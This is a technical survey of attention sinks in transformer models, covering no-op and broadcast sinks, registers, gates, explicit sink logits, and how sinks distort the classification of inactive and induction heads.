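Fesser and colleagues built a small task for each of these two kinds of sink to test whether training produces it. In the no-op task, a single attention head reads 32 random vectors, which a fixed direction divides into two groups. The head must output zero for one group and reproduce its input for the other, so it can't solve the task by always outputting zero. For the vectors that needed a zero output, the head learned to attend to a token whose value vector was close to zero. It learned this fastest when about half the vectors needed a zero output, and it also learned to use such a token when the target was a reduced output instead of zero.

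The interventions used a variant with a spare first token that was the same in every sequence. Queries that needed no update gave this token 99.29% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.22%. After multiplication by the output matrix, this token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

| Change to the trained head | Task error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
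| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Put an ordinary token's value in its place | 0.500 |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | 0.144 |

The attention map is identical in the first three rows, although the error in the third is about 27 times as high. Swapping in the sink's value from another sequence changed nothing, but it could not have had an effect because the spare token never varies.

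In the broadcast task, a model with two layers and one head per layer must find the token that points furthest along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every position. In one trained model, the selected token's value vector had a length of about 5.5, similar to the others. In the model used for interventions, the selected token received 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second.

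| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task error with no change | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Task error after setting the selected token's value to zero | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Task error after setting another token's value to zero | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error against the donor's answer, before the swap | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Error against the donor's answer, after the swap | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The swap replaces the selected token's value with that of the selected token in a second sequence, the donor. If the value carries the message, every position should receive the donor's message. This nearly happened in the second layer, but in the first layer the output barely moved towards the donor's answer.

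The two layers would look alike in a raw attention map, and the bright column would remain in both after value weighting. The first layer would even seem to matter more under zeroing. Only the swap shows that the second layer carries the message. Later steps need something from the first layer's sink, but putting a different message there doesn't change what the model sends out.

### Both kinds in a trained vision model

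DINOv2's largest model has sinks of both kinds. Fesser and colleagues plotted each sink's relative value norm against its stable rank and found two clusters. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value norms less than a fifth of the usual size. Sinks in the deeper layers had ordinary value norms and updates with a stable rank near 1. One of OpenAI's CLIP models showed a similar division.

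The token that serves as the sink also changes with depth. In both DINOv2 models examined, the main sink was the class token in early layers and patch tokens in later layers. In the smaller model, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one. Averaging over all heads would hide this specialisation.

The researchers then changed sink values in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the patches' final vectors changed. For the no-op sinks, it made little difference whether they set the value to zero, used the head's average sink value or took one from another image. Using an ordinary token's value or blocking attention to the sink changed the vectors much more. Both results fit the idea that these sinks function by supplying almost nothing.

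Setting the broadcast sinks' values to zero changed the final vectors considerably, so the model was using them. But replacing a sink's value with the head's average sink value, or with one from another image, worked nearly as well as keeping the original, relative to substituting an ordinary token's value. The tested heads therefore broadcast largely the same vector for every image, unlike the toy model, whose message was specific to its input.

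### What a long value vector leaves open

A value-weighted map would correctly keep these sinks bright, since they add a substantial vector. But a person looking for the parts of an image that influenced the model could easily take that brightness as a sign that the sinks carry information about the image. The vector's length doesn't show whether they do, because a constant vector can be as long as one that changes with every input.

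One can split the sink's value into its average over many inputs, $\bar{v}_s$, and the part that varies with the input $x$:

$$v_s(x) = \bar{v}_s + d_s(x)$$

Suppose the sink in the worked example has an average vector of length 1 and a varying part of length 0.05. With a weight of 0.90, it adds a vector of length about 0.90 to the head's output, which is 87% of the summed lengths of the three contributions. The varying part contributes only 0.045. If A's and B's contributions vary fully with the input, the sink's share of the varying contributions is about 26%.

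The right percentage depends on the purpose. The first measures what the head added, and the second measures how much of that depended on the input. Leaving out the average would hide a vector that the model needs, as the zeroing test showed, but including it without comment would make a fixed bias look like evidence about the image.

Long sink vectors are not necessarily constant across inputs. Lappe and Giese's comparison subtracts averages over images, so the registers could not have reproduced the largest model's output in that test by supplying a fixed vector. One can check this by comparing a head's sink values across inputs or swapping them between inputs.

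### What registers, gates and a global pathway changed

Registers moved the sinks without changing the sinks' function. In the largest DINOv2 model trained with four registers, the registers took over most of the attention that patches and the class token had received as sinks. These register sinks formed the same two clusters. Most had short value vectors, while a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and produced updates with a stable rank near 1.

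A register occupies a position, so a head can attend to it as either a no-op sink or a broadcast sink. This complicates the view, described in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), that gates deal with no-op sinks and registers deal with broadcast sinks. Someone who sees attention on a register still has to find out which purpose it serves.

Fesser and colleagues also tried giving broadcasts a route outside attention. Their global pathway computes one weighted average of all the tokens in each layer and adds it back to every token:

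$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_V x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_O\, g$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to 1, and $\gamma_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the average goes to token $i$. Because $g$ has no position, it can't receive attention or appear as a column in the map.

Providing the route was not enough to make the model use it. In the broadcast task, the selected token still received 91% of the attention in the second layer. Adding a penalty on the share of the attention update that is common to all tokens lowered the largest share of attention on any token to 6%, with a similar task error. Replacing $g$ with the $g$ from another sequence now changed the message, so the broadcast had moved to the new route.

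They then trained four large vision transformers without labels on the ImageNet photo dataset, for 50 passes through the data. They counted a head as having a sink on an image if at least 90% of queries gave the same token at least half their attention. They called a sink no-op if its value norm was at most 0.2 times the other tokens' average, and broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | All sinks per image | Classification accuracy |
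|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2% |
| Output gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6% |

In the paper's interpretation, the gate removed the need for no-op sinks but moved shared computation into broadcast sinks, and the pathway then took over most of that computation. If so, gating a model could leave it with more of the sinks that are hardest to interpret. The model with the fewest sinks also had the lowest accuracy, so an attention map with few sinks is weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

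The counts are small, though. The gated model has sinks in about 1% of the 368 heads checked per image. The fall in no-op sinks also depends on the counting rule. Under a stricter rule, which required every query to give the sink at least half its attention, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose under that rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Each model comes from a single training run, and the two models with the pathway also started with a different scaling of their attention layers.

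A bigger problem is that the count uses the length of the value vectors, which a gated head computes before it applies the gate. If the gate is nearly closed, even a sink with a long value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. There is also less training pressure to shorten that vector when the gate can suppress the head's output instead. Some of the 3.80 broadcast sinks could therefore be no-ops in effect.

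The drop from 3.80 to 0.53 doesn't resolve this objection, because the combined model's penalty applies to the attention update before the gate. It would therefore discourage long shared vectors whether or not they reached the residual stream. Setting the sinks' values to zero in the gated model would show how many mattered, but the replacement tests used pretrained models instead.

Separate training runs, three per design, indirectly support the idea that gates and registers serve different functions. On a test of labelling each part of a photograph, the average score was 0.438 for the standard model, 0.476 or 0.480 with a gate, and 0.499 with registers. With both, it was 0.522 or 0.524, depending on the type of gate. The gains partly add up, as one would expect if gates and registers each contributed something the other didn't, but the scores don't show what either contributed.

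The pathway also creates a new way to misread an attention map, because communication that used to appear as a bright column now happens outside attention. Someone who plots only attention would see fewer stripes and might conclude that the model shares less information. One could avoid this by plotting the weights $\pi_j$ for each layer alongside the map.

### First-token sinks in models with a sink logit

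Language models offer a simpler test of whether an explicit sink can do everything an ordinary sink does. In gpt-oss-20B, many heads still attend heavily to the first token even though the model has a sink logit. There should be little need for this if sinks only absorb unused attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that attention to the first token rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because gpt-oss alternates ordinary attention layers with layers in which heads can attend only to nearby tokens. In those layers, the first token can't serve as a sink for tokens that are too far away to attend to it.

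In that paper, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues suggest that the missing value vector is the cause. A sink logit can reduce a head's output but can't add anything to it. If the model also needs a fixed vector, it has to get one from a real token, and the first token is always available. They do not test this hypothesis by training gpt-oss with a value vector attached to its sink.

Gu and colleagues' results in small models count against the explanation that gpt-oss has first-token sinks because its sink logits lack a value vector. Their extra key had a value fixed at zero, so it couldn't add anything to the output either, yet no head kept a first-token sink. However, the extra key's score can vary with the query, while a sink logit is fixed. The missing key may therefore explain the first-token sinks in gpt-oss equally well. But Gu and colleagues' models had about 60 million parameters,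 and a model with 20 billion may use a fixed vector in ways that small ones don't.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, also saw first-token sinks persist when it tried a gpt-oss-style learned sink in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). The learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in several others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. The extra parameter did not consistently improve perplexity, so MiniMax left it out of the final design.

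The company's design divides the text into blocks and trains a selector to choose which blocks each group of heads can attend to. The selector learned to include the opening block without being forced to. Access to the first token seems to have been useful to the model, although the selector was also trained to copy the heads' existing attention.

These maps are harder to interpret when the first token still acts as a sink alongside the learned one. Suppose that in one row the learned sink takes 0.20 of the attention, the first token 0.60 and the rest of the text 0.20. The visible row sums to 0.80, which suggests an active head, but the head is mostly idle if the first token's value vector is close to zero. The amount by which the visible row falls short of 1 reliably measures inactivity only in heads where the first token is no longer a sink, so someone studying gpt-oss still has to check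 the first token's value vector in each head.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) changed the strength of the first-token sink by editing hidden states before the sink formed. The edits, made after a layer had computed its attention, changed how the variation between tokens was spread across directions but kept the total variation and the average hidden state the same. In gpt-oss, this strengthened the later sink by 0.056 relative to random edits of the same size. Similar edits weakened it by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1. The sink in gpt-oss therefore depends on what earlier layers have computed, but the experiment doesn't show what purpose the sink serves.

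### What happens in gated language models

Gates are more effective than sink logits at removing sinks from language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates computed from a token's current vector eliminated sinks with little effect on perplexity, while gates that were fixed or depended only on the token's position or initial embedding did not eliminate them. The paper concludes that ordinary sinks act as a gate that depends on the text read so far. This also favours the missing-key explanation for gpt-oss, although a sink logit is not quite a fixed gate, since its effect varies with the scores of the real tokens.

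Whether a sink counts as eliminated depends partly on the measure. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating mostly left the sink in the same place and reduced its attention by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. A fourfold reduction would take a sink with an average weight of 0.60 down to 0.15, below the usual detection threshold of 0.3. In the paper's tests, an end-of-text marker inserted into a passage became the strongest sink 88% to 95% of the time without a gate and 71% to 99% with one. The gated models still concentrated attention on the same kind of token, but less strongly.

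The contribution of those weaker sinks is unknown. A literature search found no test for broadcast sinks in gated language models. The evidence that gating increases broadcast sinks comes only from vision transformers. So do the swap experiments showing that these sinks' vectors are nearly constant, and the finding that registers keep both kinds of sink. These results may not hold for language models.

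Vision transformers and left-to-right language models also differ in structure, which is another reason for caution. In a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other, so a sink can collect information about the whole image and pass it back to other tokens. A start-of-text marker in a left-to-right language model can't attend to the text after it, so a long value vector there would be a fixed bias. Only the amount of attention it receives could depend on the text. A sink on a later full stop or line break could carry information about the words before it, so it would need a separate test.

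### What the remaining sinks might be for

One proposed function of sinks is to keep tokens' vectors from becoming too similar to be useful after many layers of attention. Barbero and colleagues bound how much a change in one token can affect another by multiplying the attention weights along each path between them and adding up the products. For a path through four layers with a weight of 0.5 at each step, the product is 0.0625. If sinks reduce each weight to 0.05, the product falls to about 0.000006. The full bound also includes a constant for each layer and paths along the residual connection.

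In an experiment on Gemma 7B, researchers changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the model. It spread much more when they removed the start-of-text token, and the attention maps became smoother. This is good evidence that the attention weight on the sink limits mixing between tokens, although deleting the token also removed its value vector.

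A sink can limit mixing without being empty. A broadcast sink that adds the same fixed vector to every token also keeps the differences between tokens intact. A head that gives 90% of its weight to a sink logit limits mixing as much as one that gives that weight to the first token. Limiting mixing therefore doesn't explain why the first token remains a sink in gpt-oss, unless the sink logit is a less flexible way to hold attention back.

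If the first token supplies a bias, a sink logit could not replace it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that take inputs such as sound and images as well as text. It finds that the sinks' value vectors are short but consistently structured, and argues that a short vector can still matter. Turning each head's output towards the sink's value direction, without changing the output's length, improved the models' performance.

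Many short vectors can add up to a long one if they point in similar directions. Suppose 30 heads each add a vector of length 0.045 from the sink, all in the same direction. Their sum has length 1.35. If each head also adds a vector of length 0.1 from the text, and these are all perpendicular to each other, their sum has length of only about 0.55. A value-weighted map of any single head would show the sink contributing less than the text, although it contributes more across the layer. Real heads may not align this closely, and an edit that improves a model doesn't show that the original model relied on the same direction.

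*What are you sinking?* proposes a related role for sinks, as reference points that give the model's internal vectors a stable coordinate system. It treats them as a basic geometric feature of transformers, not an artefact of the architecture. Perplexity changes little when gates remove most of the sink, which makes it hard to argue that transformers need this particular arrangement, though a gated model could establish its reference points in another way.

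Sinks may also be tied to rescaling. The first token's vector often contains a few enormous coordinates, called massive activations. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so one enormous coordinate shrinks all the others. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and one of them grows to 1,000, normalisation reduces the rest to about 0.06. Fesser and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2026), who call rescaling driven by such outliers essential for training large language models. A sink logit could replace a sink's rescaling of the attention weights, but not the rescaling of the residual stream.

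Massive activations help create sinks in some models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward network adds to the start-of-text token in LLaMA3-8B. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to at least 100 times their length. The share of attention heads with a sink on that token fell from 85–100% to zero.

But a head can also produce a sink without them. In a simplified head without normalisation, Fesser and colleagues show that the sink's score is

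$$S_{is} = \frac{\lambda_i \sigma \gamma_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the query's token has the feature that should switch the head off, $\sigma$ measures how strongly the head's query and key matrices respond to that feature, and $\gamma_s$ is the length of the sink token's vector. Training can raise the score by giving the sink token a massive activation, which increases $\gamma_s$, or by increasing $\sigma$ while the length of the sink token's vector stays moderate.

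The gating experiments by Qiu and colleagues also separate the sink from the large activations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Qiu's gate with a separate value for each head reduced both the sink and the average largest activation, which fell from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads in a layer also reduced the activations but left much of the sink in place.

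## Classifying attention heads with and without sinks

Attention to the first token is a poor definition of what a head does, because a gate can remove most of a language model's first-token sink with little effect on perplexity. Researchers still often count a head as inactive if most of its weight goes to the first token, and they name each head after the token it attends to most. Sinks can make both classifications wrong. A head can be inactive without a first-token sink or active with one, and a strong sink takes weight from the token the head would otherwise be named after.

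### Heads that are dormant on some text

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer, single-head transformer on an artificial task. Each sequence begins with a start token, and most characters are sampled with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous character. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character copies the one before the trigger.

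The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Setting the head's output to zero made copying worse than random guessing but did not affect the other predictions. Removing the feed-forward network instead reduced the other predictions to near-random levels, but copying stayed much better than chance.

Guo and colleagues call a head active on a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little, so the same head can be active on some tokens and dormant on others. In Llama 2 7B, for example, they found a head in layer 16 that attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing its output made the model's predictions much worse on code and had minimal effect on Wikipedia. Someone who tested the head only on Wikipedia would have called it unnecessary. The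 researchers chose this head because it is easy to describe when it is active, and they say that the conditions for other heads may be subtler.

Their theory also explains why a first-token sink should indicate that a head is dormant. If the start token has a short value vector, training raises its score for queries where the head's output isn't useful. The extra attention then pushes the value vector closer to zero. By the end of training, the sink's score is almost the same for all such queries. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, it varied much less across 128 different query tokens than the scores of ordinary tokens did. Whether a head becomes active therefore seems to depend mainly on whether another token scores high enough to compete with the sink.

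### Twelve scores for inactivity

This reasoning works only if the first token is the sink and has a short value vector. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared it with other ways of finding inactive heads. They used six measurements:

| Measurement for each head | Head counts as inactive if it is |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
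| Average entropy of the attention rows | Low, so attention falls on few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of all value vectors | Short |
| Length of the output at the last token | Short |
| Average length of the output at all tokens | Short |

Each measurement has a second version that divides it by the average for heads in the same layer, which makes twelve scores. For the average output length of head $h$ in a layer with $H$ heads, the second version is

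$$s_h = \frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} n_{h'}}, \qquad n_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|o_i^{(h)}\|$$

where $o_i^{(h)}$ is the head's output at position $i$. A head with $s_h = 0.1$ has outputs a tenth as long as its layer's average. This makes layers comparable, since the same length can be unusually large in one layer and unusually small in another.

The researchers ran 14 ordinary softmax models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. For each question, they computed a score for every head, set the outputs of all heads beyond a threshold to zero, and checked the answer. The heads they removed could therefore differ from question to question. They tried seven thresholds per score, chosen to remove between 0% and 30% of heads, and recorded the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. Averaged by model family, the results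 are:

| Model family | Models | Removable heads, by first-token weight | Removable heads, by the best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4 | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All | 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The 12.2% figure overstates how well the alternatives perform, because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen after the results are known, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Normalised output length was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and identified 7.29% of heads as removable in a ninth. Even if it had identified none in the other five, its average would be 8.8%, nearly twice the figure for first-token weight. First-token weight was the best score in three models, by at most 1.2 percentage points.

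Classifying heads by first-token weight worked worst in the OLMo-2 family, probably because those models often use a second sink later in the text. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink instead of the first. If a head puts 0.45 of its attention on each of two tokens with near-zero value vectors, its first-token weight is only 0.45, although 90% of its attention adds almost nothing to the head's output.

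The scores also classify different heads as inactive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set each score's threshold so that about 10% of heads counted as inactive. Apart from the normalised version of first-token weight, no score shared more than 19% of its inactive heads with first-token weight. Choosing heads at random would give an overlap of about 10%.

### Thresholds and the limits of the removal test

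For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the researchers also found the threshold at which each score would classify 15% of heads as inactive. They did this on MMLU and two other tests, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to):

| Score | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token weight | 0.077 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Normalised output length | 0.457 | 0.435 | 0.473 |

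The usual sink threshold of 0.3 would therefore classify fewer than 15% of this model's heads as inactive on all three tests. First-token weight also identified inactive heads in different layers, including more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 on MMLU and more than half of those in layer 3 on PIQA.

Part of the difference comes from text length. The MMLU prompts included five worked examples and ran to about 3,000 tokens, while the PIQA prompts had no examples. First-token weight tends to fall in longer texts because each query has more tokens to attend to. The comparison is good evidence against using one threshold everywhere, but it doesn't separate the effects of length and subject matter.

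The results for individual models are noisy. On PIQA, first-token weight identified 31.30% of heads as removable in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and none in the base model, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report that fine-tuning barely changes the heads' scores. The averages are more convincing because first-token weight found fewer removable heads than the best other score on every test. It found 10.0% compared with 21.4% on PIQA, and 6.9% compared with 14.5% on WinoGrande.

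Output length has a built-in advantage here, since zeroing a short vector is a small change. It is a good guide to which heads can be removed, but a head with a long output that later layers ignore would still count as active. The result also depends on the type of ablation. As with broadcast sinks, zeroing a head that adds the same long vector to every token could damage the model, while replacing its output with its average would change almost nothing.

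*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* tested the assumption behind first-token weight more directly, by setting the first token's value vector to zero in Qwen3-8B. Doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention changed MMLU accuracy from 75.42% to 75.46%. Doing it in all heads reduced accuracy to 50.27%. The paper calls the loss from changing all heads negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of about 25 points. In Qwen3-14B, changing all heads reduced accuracy only from 79.05% to 74.67%.

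The first token's value vector therefore seems to be dispensable where the sink is strong, but not always where it is weaker. Even where the sink is strong, the whole head may not be dispensable, because the edit keeps what the head reads from other tokens. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that several models depend on the heads it classifies by their attention to the first token. In Pythia and OLMo, ablation showed this after about 2 billion training tokens, well before the attention pattern had formed. In OLMoE, the heads' preference for the first token later became six times sharper, but the damage from ablating them barely changed. Sink strength is thus a poor measure of how much a model depends on a head.

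### How a sink hides a head's function

Researchers usually identify induction heads with a score that they calculate from raw attention weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) takes the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to, on random text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) shows the model two copies of a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens, and averages the weight on the target over all but the last position of the second copy:

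$$I = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{N-1} A_{N+m,\,m+1}}{N-1}$$

The token at position $N+m$ in the second copy also occurred at position $m$, so the token at $m+1$ is the one that followed it the first time.

Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the sink, 0.09 to this induction target and 0.01 to everything else. Its raw induction score is 0.09, which looks weak. But if one leaves out the sink and rescales the rest to sum to 1, the score is 0.90. With $a$ for the sink's weight and $A_t$ for the target's, the raw score is the product of two quantities:

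$$A_t = \underbrace{(1-a)}_{\text{amount}} \times \underbrace{\frac{A_t}{1-a}}_{\text{direction}} = 0.10 \times 0.90$$

The direction shows which real tokens the head attends to most, and the amount shows how much attention it gives to real tokens in total. A low raw score can come from a head that consistently attends to the induction target but gives little attention to real tokens, or from a fully active head that spreads its attention widely.

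The difference can change a head's label. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls a head an induction head if its induction score exceeds 0.15, a previous-token head if its attention to the previous token exceeds 0.20, and a sink head if its attention to the first token exceeds 0.30. It then divides each value by its threshold and labels the head only if the largest result is at least 1.5 times the next largest. The head in the example would be a sink head. If it gave 0.60 to the sink and 0.35 to the target, it would pass both thresholds but get no label, because the results, 2.0 and 2.3, are too close. Sink heads made up 35% to 63% of all heads in the models studied, so the labels could omit many heads' clear preferences among real tokens.

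A longer text doesn't solve this. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) divides each kind of attention by what an even spread would give, and puts the head in the class with the highest ratio if that ratio exceeds 30. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the example's induction target has a ratio of about 90, which exceeds the threshold, but the sink has a ratio of about 900, so the head still goes into the first-token class.

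Researchers also disagree about which token an induction head should attend to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) both measure attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. When *Many Circuits* switched to the token after the earlier occurrence, 86.9% of heads kept the same classification. Comparing papers therefore requires checking which token they measure attention to, as well as how they treat the sink.

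### Why the amount still matters

Using only the rescaled score would create the opposite problem. A head that gives 0.999 to the sink, 0.0009 to the induction target and 0.0001 to other tokens also has a rescaled score of 0.90. Unless the target's value vector is extremely long, this head does almost nothing, so it would be a mistake to call it a strong induction head.

Averaging across queries can hide the same problem. Suppose one query gives real tokens 0.80 of its attention, including 0.72 to the induction target, while another gives them 0.01, including 0.001 to the target. The target's share of the attention on real tokens is 0.90 for the first query and 0.10 for the second, which average to 0.50. Summing the weights across queries before dividing gives 0.721/0.81, or 0.89. This better describes what the head does, because a query on which the head was almost switched off has little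 influence on the result.

An average is also not enough to describe how much attention a head gives its target. A head that gives the target 0.09 on every query has the same raw score as one that gives it 0.90 on a tenth of queries and nothing on the rest. Guo and colleagues describe the second kind of head, and only the values for individual queries would distinguish it from the first.

In some heads, the amount of attention on the start token could carry information. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs an induction head that uses the start token for smoothing, a statistical method that adds small artificial counts to avoid overconfident predictions from few observations. If each earlier match and the start token all count as 1, the head gives half its attention to a single match, but 90% to nine matches combined. Rescaling without the start token turns both figures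 into 100%, which hides the difference in evidence. Because this head was designed, it shows a possible use of attention to the start token but doesn't establish how trained language models generally use it.

### Reporting direction and amount

Some methods already correct for sinks, but they don't always keep both quantities. The head detector in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* can leave out attention to the start token, but doesn't by default. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) multiplies attention weights by the length of the value vectors, then rescales them to sum to 1. In the example, if the sink's value vector has length 0.02 and the others have length 1, the induction score becomes 0.76. This is much closer to the head's preference among real tokens, but the rescaling hides how little the head added.

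*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 102,400 queries and classified each head's attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or an induction target. It excludes attention to sinks from these shares and reports it separately as each head's rate of abstention. Over all heads, about half of the remaining attention went to the query's own token or the 64 before it, including 8.1% to the previous token. Only 3.4% went to induction targets.

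These figures depend on a broad definition of a sink, which covers the start token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in its stretch of text. A word that is useful to many queries could exceed that 5% threshold, and attention to it would then count as abstention. Attention to a broadcast sink would also count as abstention.

A head's classification also depends on the text, because the same head can be an induction head on one query and look like a sink head on another. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.94 on the induction test. On ordinary web text, it ranked 203rd of 208 heads in a survey of individual token occurrences, and the paper describes it as being at rest there. *Function Induction and Task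 Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern within a single task. Many heads in the mechanism it traced attended to the start token, mostly at positions that had no causal role in the task.

Even with the right text and the sink removed, attention weights show which tokens a head reads, but not how its output affects the prediction. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and whose relevant clue is "Eiffel Tower". One head gives the clue a weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the direction that would raise the score of "Yuki". Attention-based methods select this head, while the paper's method selects another whose output supports the answer. Similarly, a high induction score shows that a head attends to the right token, but not that it makes that token more likely to come next.

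### What explicit sinks would add

An explicit sink or gate would provide a separate reading of inactivity for every query. The head in the example could do the same work under three designs, but the usual induction score would not be the same in all of them:

| Design | Raw induction score | Where to find the amount of 0.10 | Score without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sink | 0.09 | One minus the first token's weight | 0.90 |
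| Sink logit | 0.09 | Sum of the visible row | 0.90 |
| Output gate | 0.90 | Gate value | 0.90 |

A sink logit doesn't correct the raw score, because the learned sink takes weight from the induction target as the first token did. An output gate raises the score from 0.09 to 0.90 without changing what the head adds to the residual stream, so the gated model would appear to have gained an induction head at a threshold of 0.15. Anyone comparing induction head counts in gated and ordinary models should therefore use the score computed without the sink, and report separately how much each head adds.

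Attention weight on the first token would also stop working as a test of inactivity. Guo and colleagues trained a version of their small model with rectified attention, which has no softmax. The model learned the task, but the start token never became a sink. A test based on attention to the first token would have missed that the head still had nothing to copy at most positions.

The closest existing work on large models measures how active heads are but does not identify their functions. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE* defined a head's activity as one minus the sink logit's share of attention in two gpt-oss models, and as the average gate value in Qwen3-Next. For the gpt-oss models, it averaged activity over 500 school mathematics problems. In all three models, a few heads were consistently active and many were mostly inactive, much as in ordinary models. The researchers did not remove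 the apparently inactive heads to test whether the models would work without them.

These readings can also miss a second sink. The paper acknowledges that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4 despite the learned sink, and first-token sinks also persist in gpt-oss. It suggests subtracting the attention to every sink-like position:

$$G_i = 1 - \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}$$

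where $S$ includes the learned sink and any token that combines a high weight with a short value vector. This corrects the amount but requires the value vectors again. The same applies to gated models, where a token can still act as a sink before the gate scales the output.

A high reading doesn't guarantee a large contribution either. A head with a gate of 0.50 and an attention output of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05, while one with a gate of 0.10 and an attention output of length 10 adds a vector of length 1. Training can also change the readings. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary softmax model, with a penalty for unequal activity, nearly all its heads had high activity scores afterward. They regard this as a failure to balance the work, because the less active heads had only adjusted to match the dominant ones.

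A literature search found no study that identifies induction or previous-token heads in gpt-oss. The removal tests and most of the functional scores come from ordinary softmax models, so it is an inference that their lessons apply to models with explicit sinks or gates. One could test this by repeating Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiment on gpt-oss and a gated model, adding sink probability or gate value as a score. In the gated model, the length of each head's output would have to be measured after the gate is applied.

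## Tracing circuits in models with explicit sinks or sparse attention

If a sink leads researchers to mislabel a head, the error can cause more trouble in a circuit, where they have to explain how each head's output depends on other components. They also have to explain an ordinary sink itself. The architecture doesn't supply it, so the model has to build it from parameters that also do other work, and every circuit that includes a head with a sink depends on this mechanism.

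### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the construction in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and a learned bias to every query and key. If $x_i$ is the vector a head receives at position $i$, the score before division by $\sqrt{d}$ is

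$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_iW_q(x_jW_k)^\top + x_iW_q b_k^\top + b_q(x_jW_k)^\top + b_q b_k^\top$$

Softmax cancels the two terms that contain the key bias $b_k$, because they are the same for every key in a row. The first term compares the two tokens. The remaining term, $b_q(x_jW_k)^\top$, doesn't depend on the query's token, so it shifts the score of position $j$ equally for every query. In most of the deeper layers, this shift is far larger for the first token than for any other.

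The first token gets a high attention score whatever the text is. This happens because the first layer's feed-forward network produces three very large coordinates at the first position, and the key matrices of later heads turn these into keys that point in much the same direction as the query bias $b_q$.

The researchers changed one part of this mechanism at a time on 300 short texts, taken from film reviews, maths problems and code. They measured the average weight on the first token from tokens in the second half of each text, in layers 4 to 11:

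| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap their raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99% |
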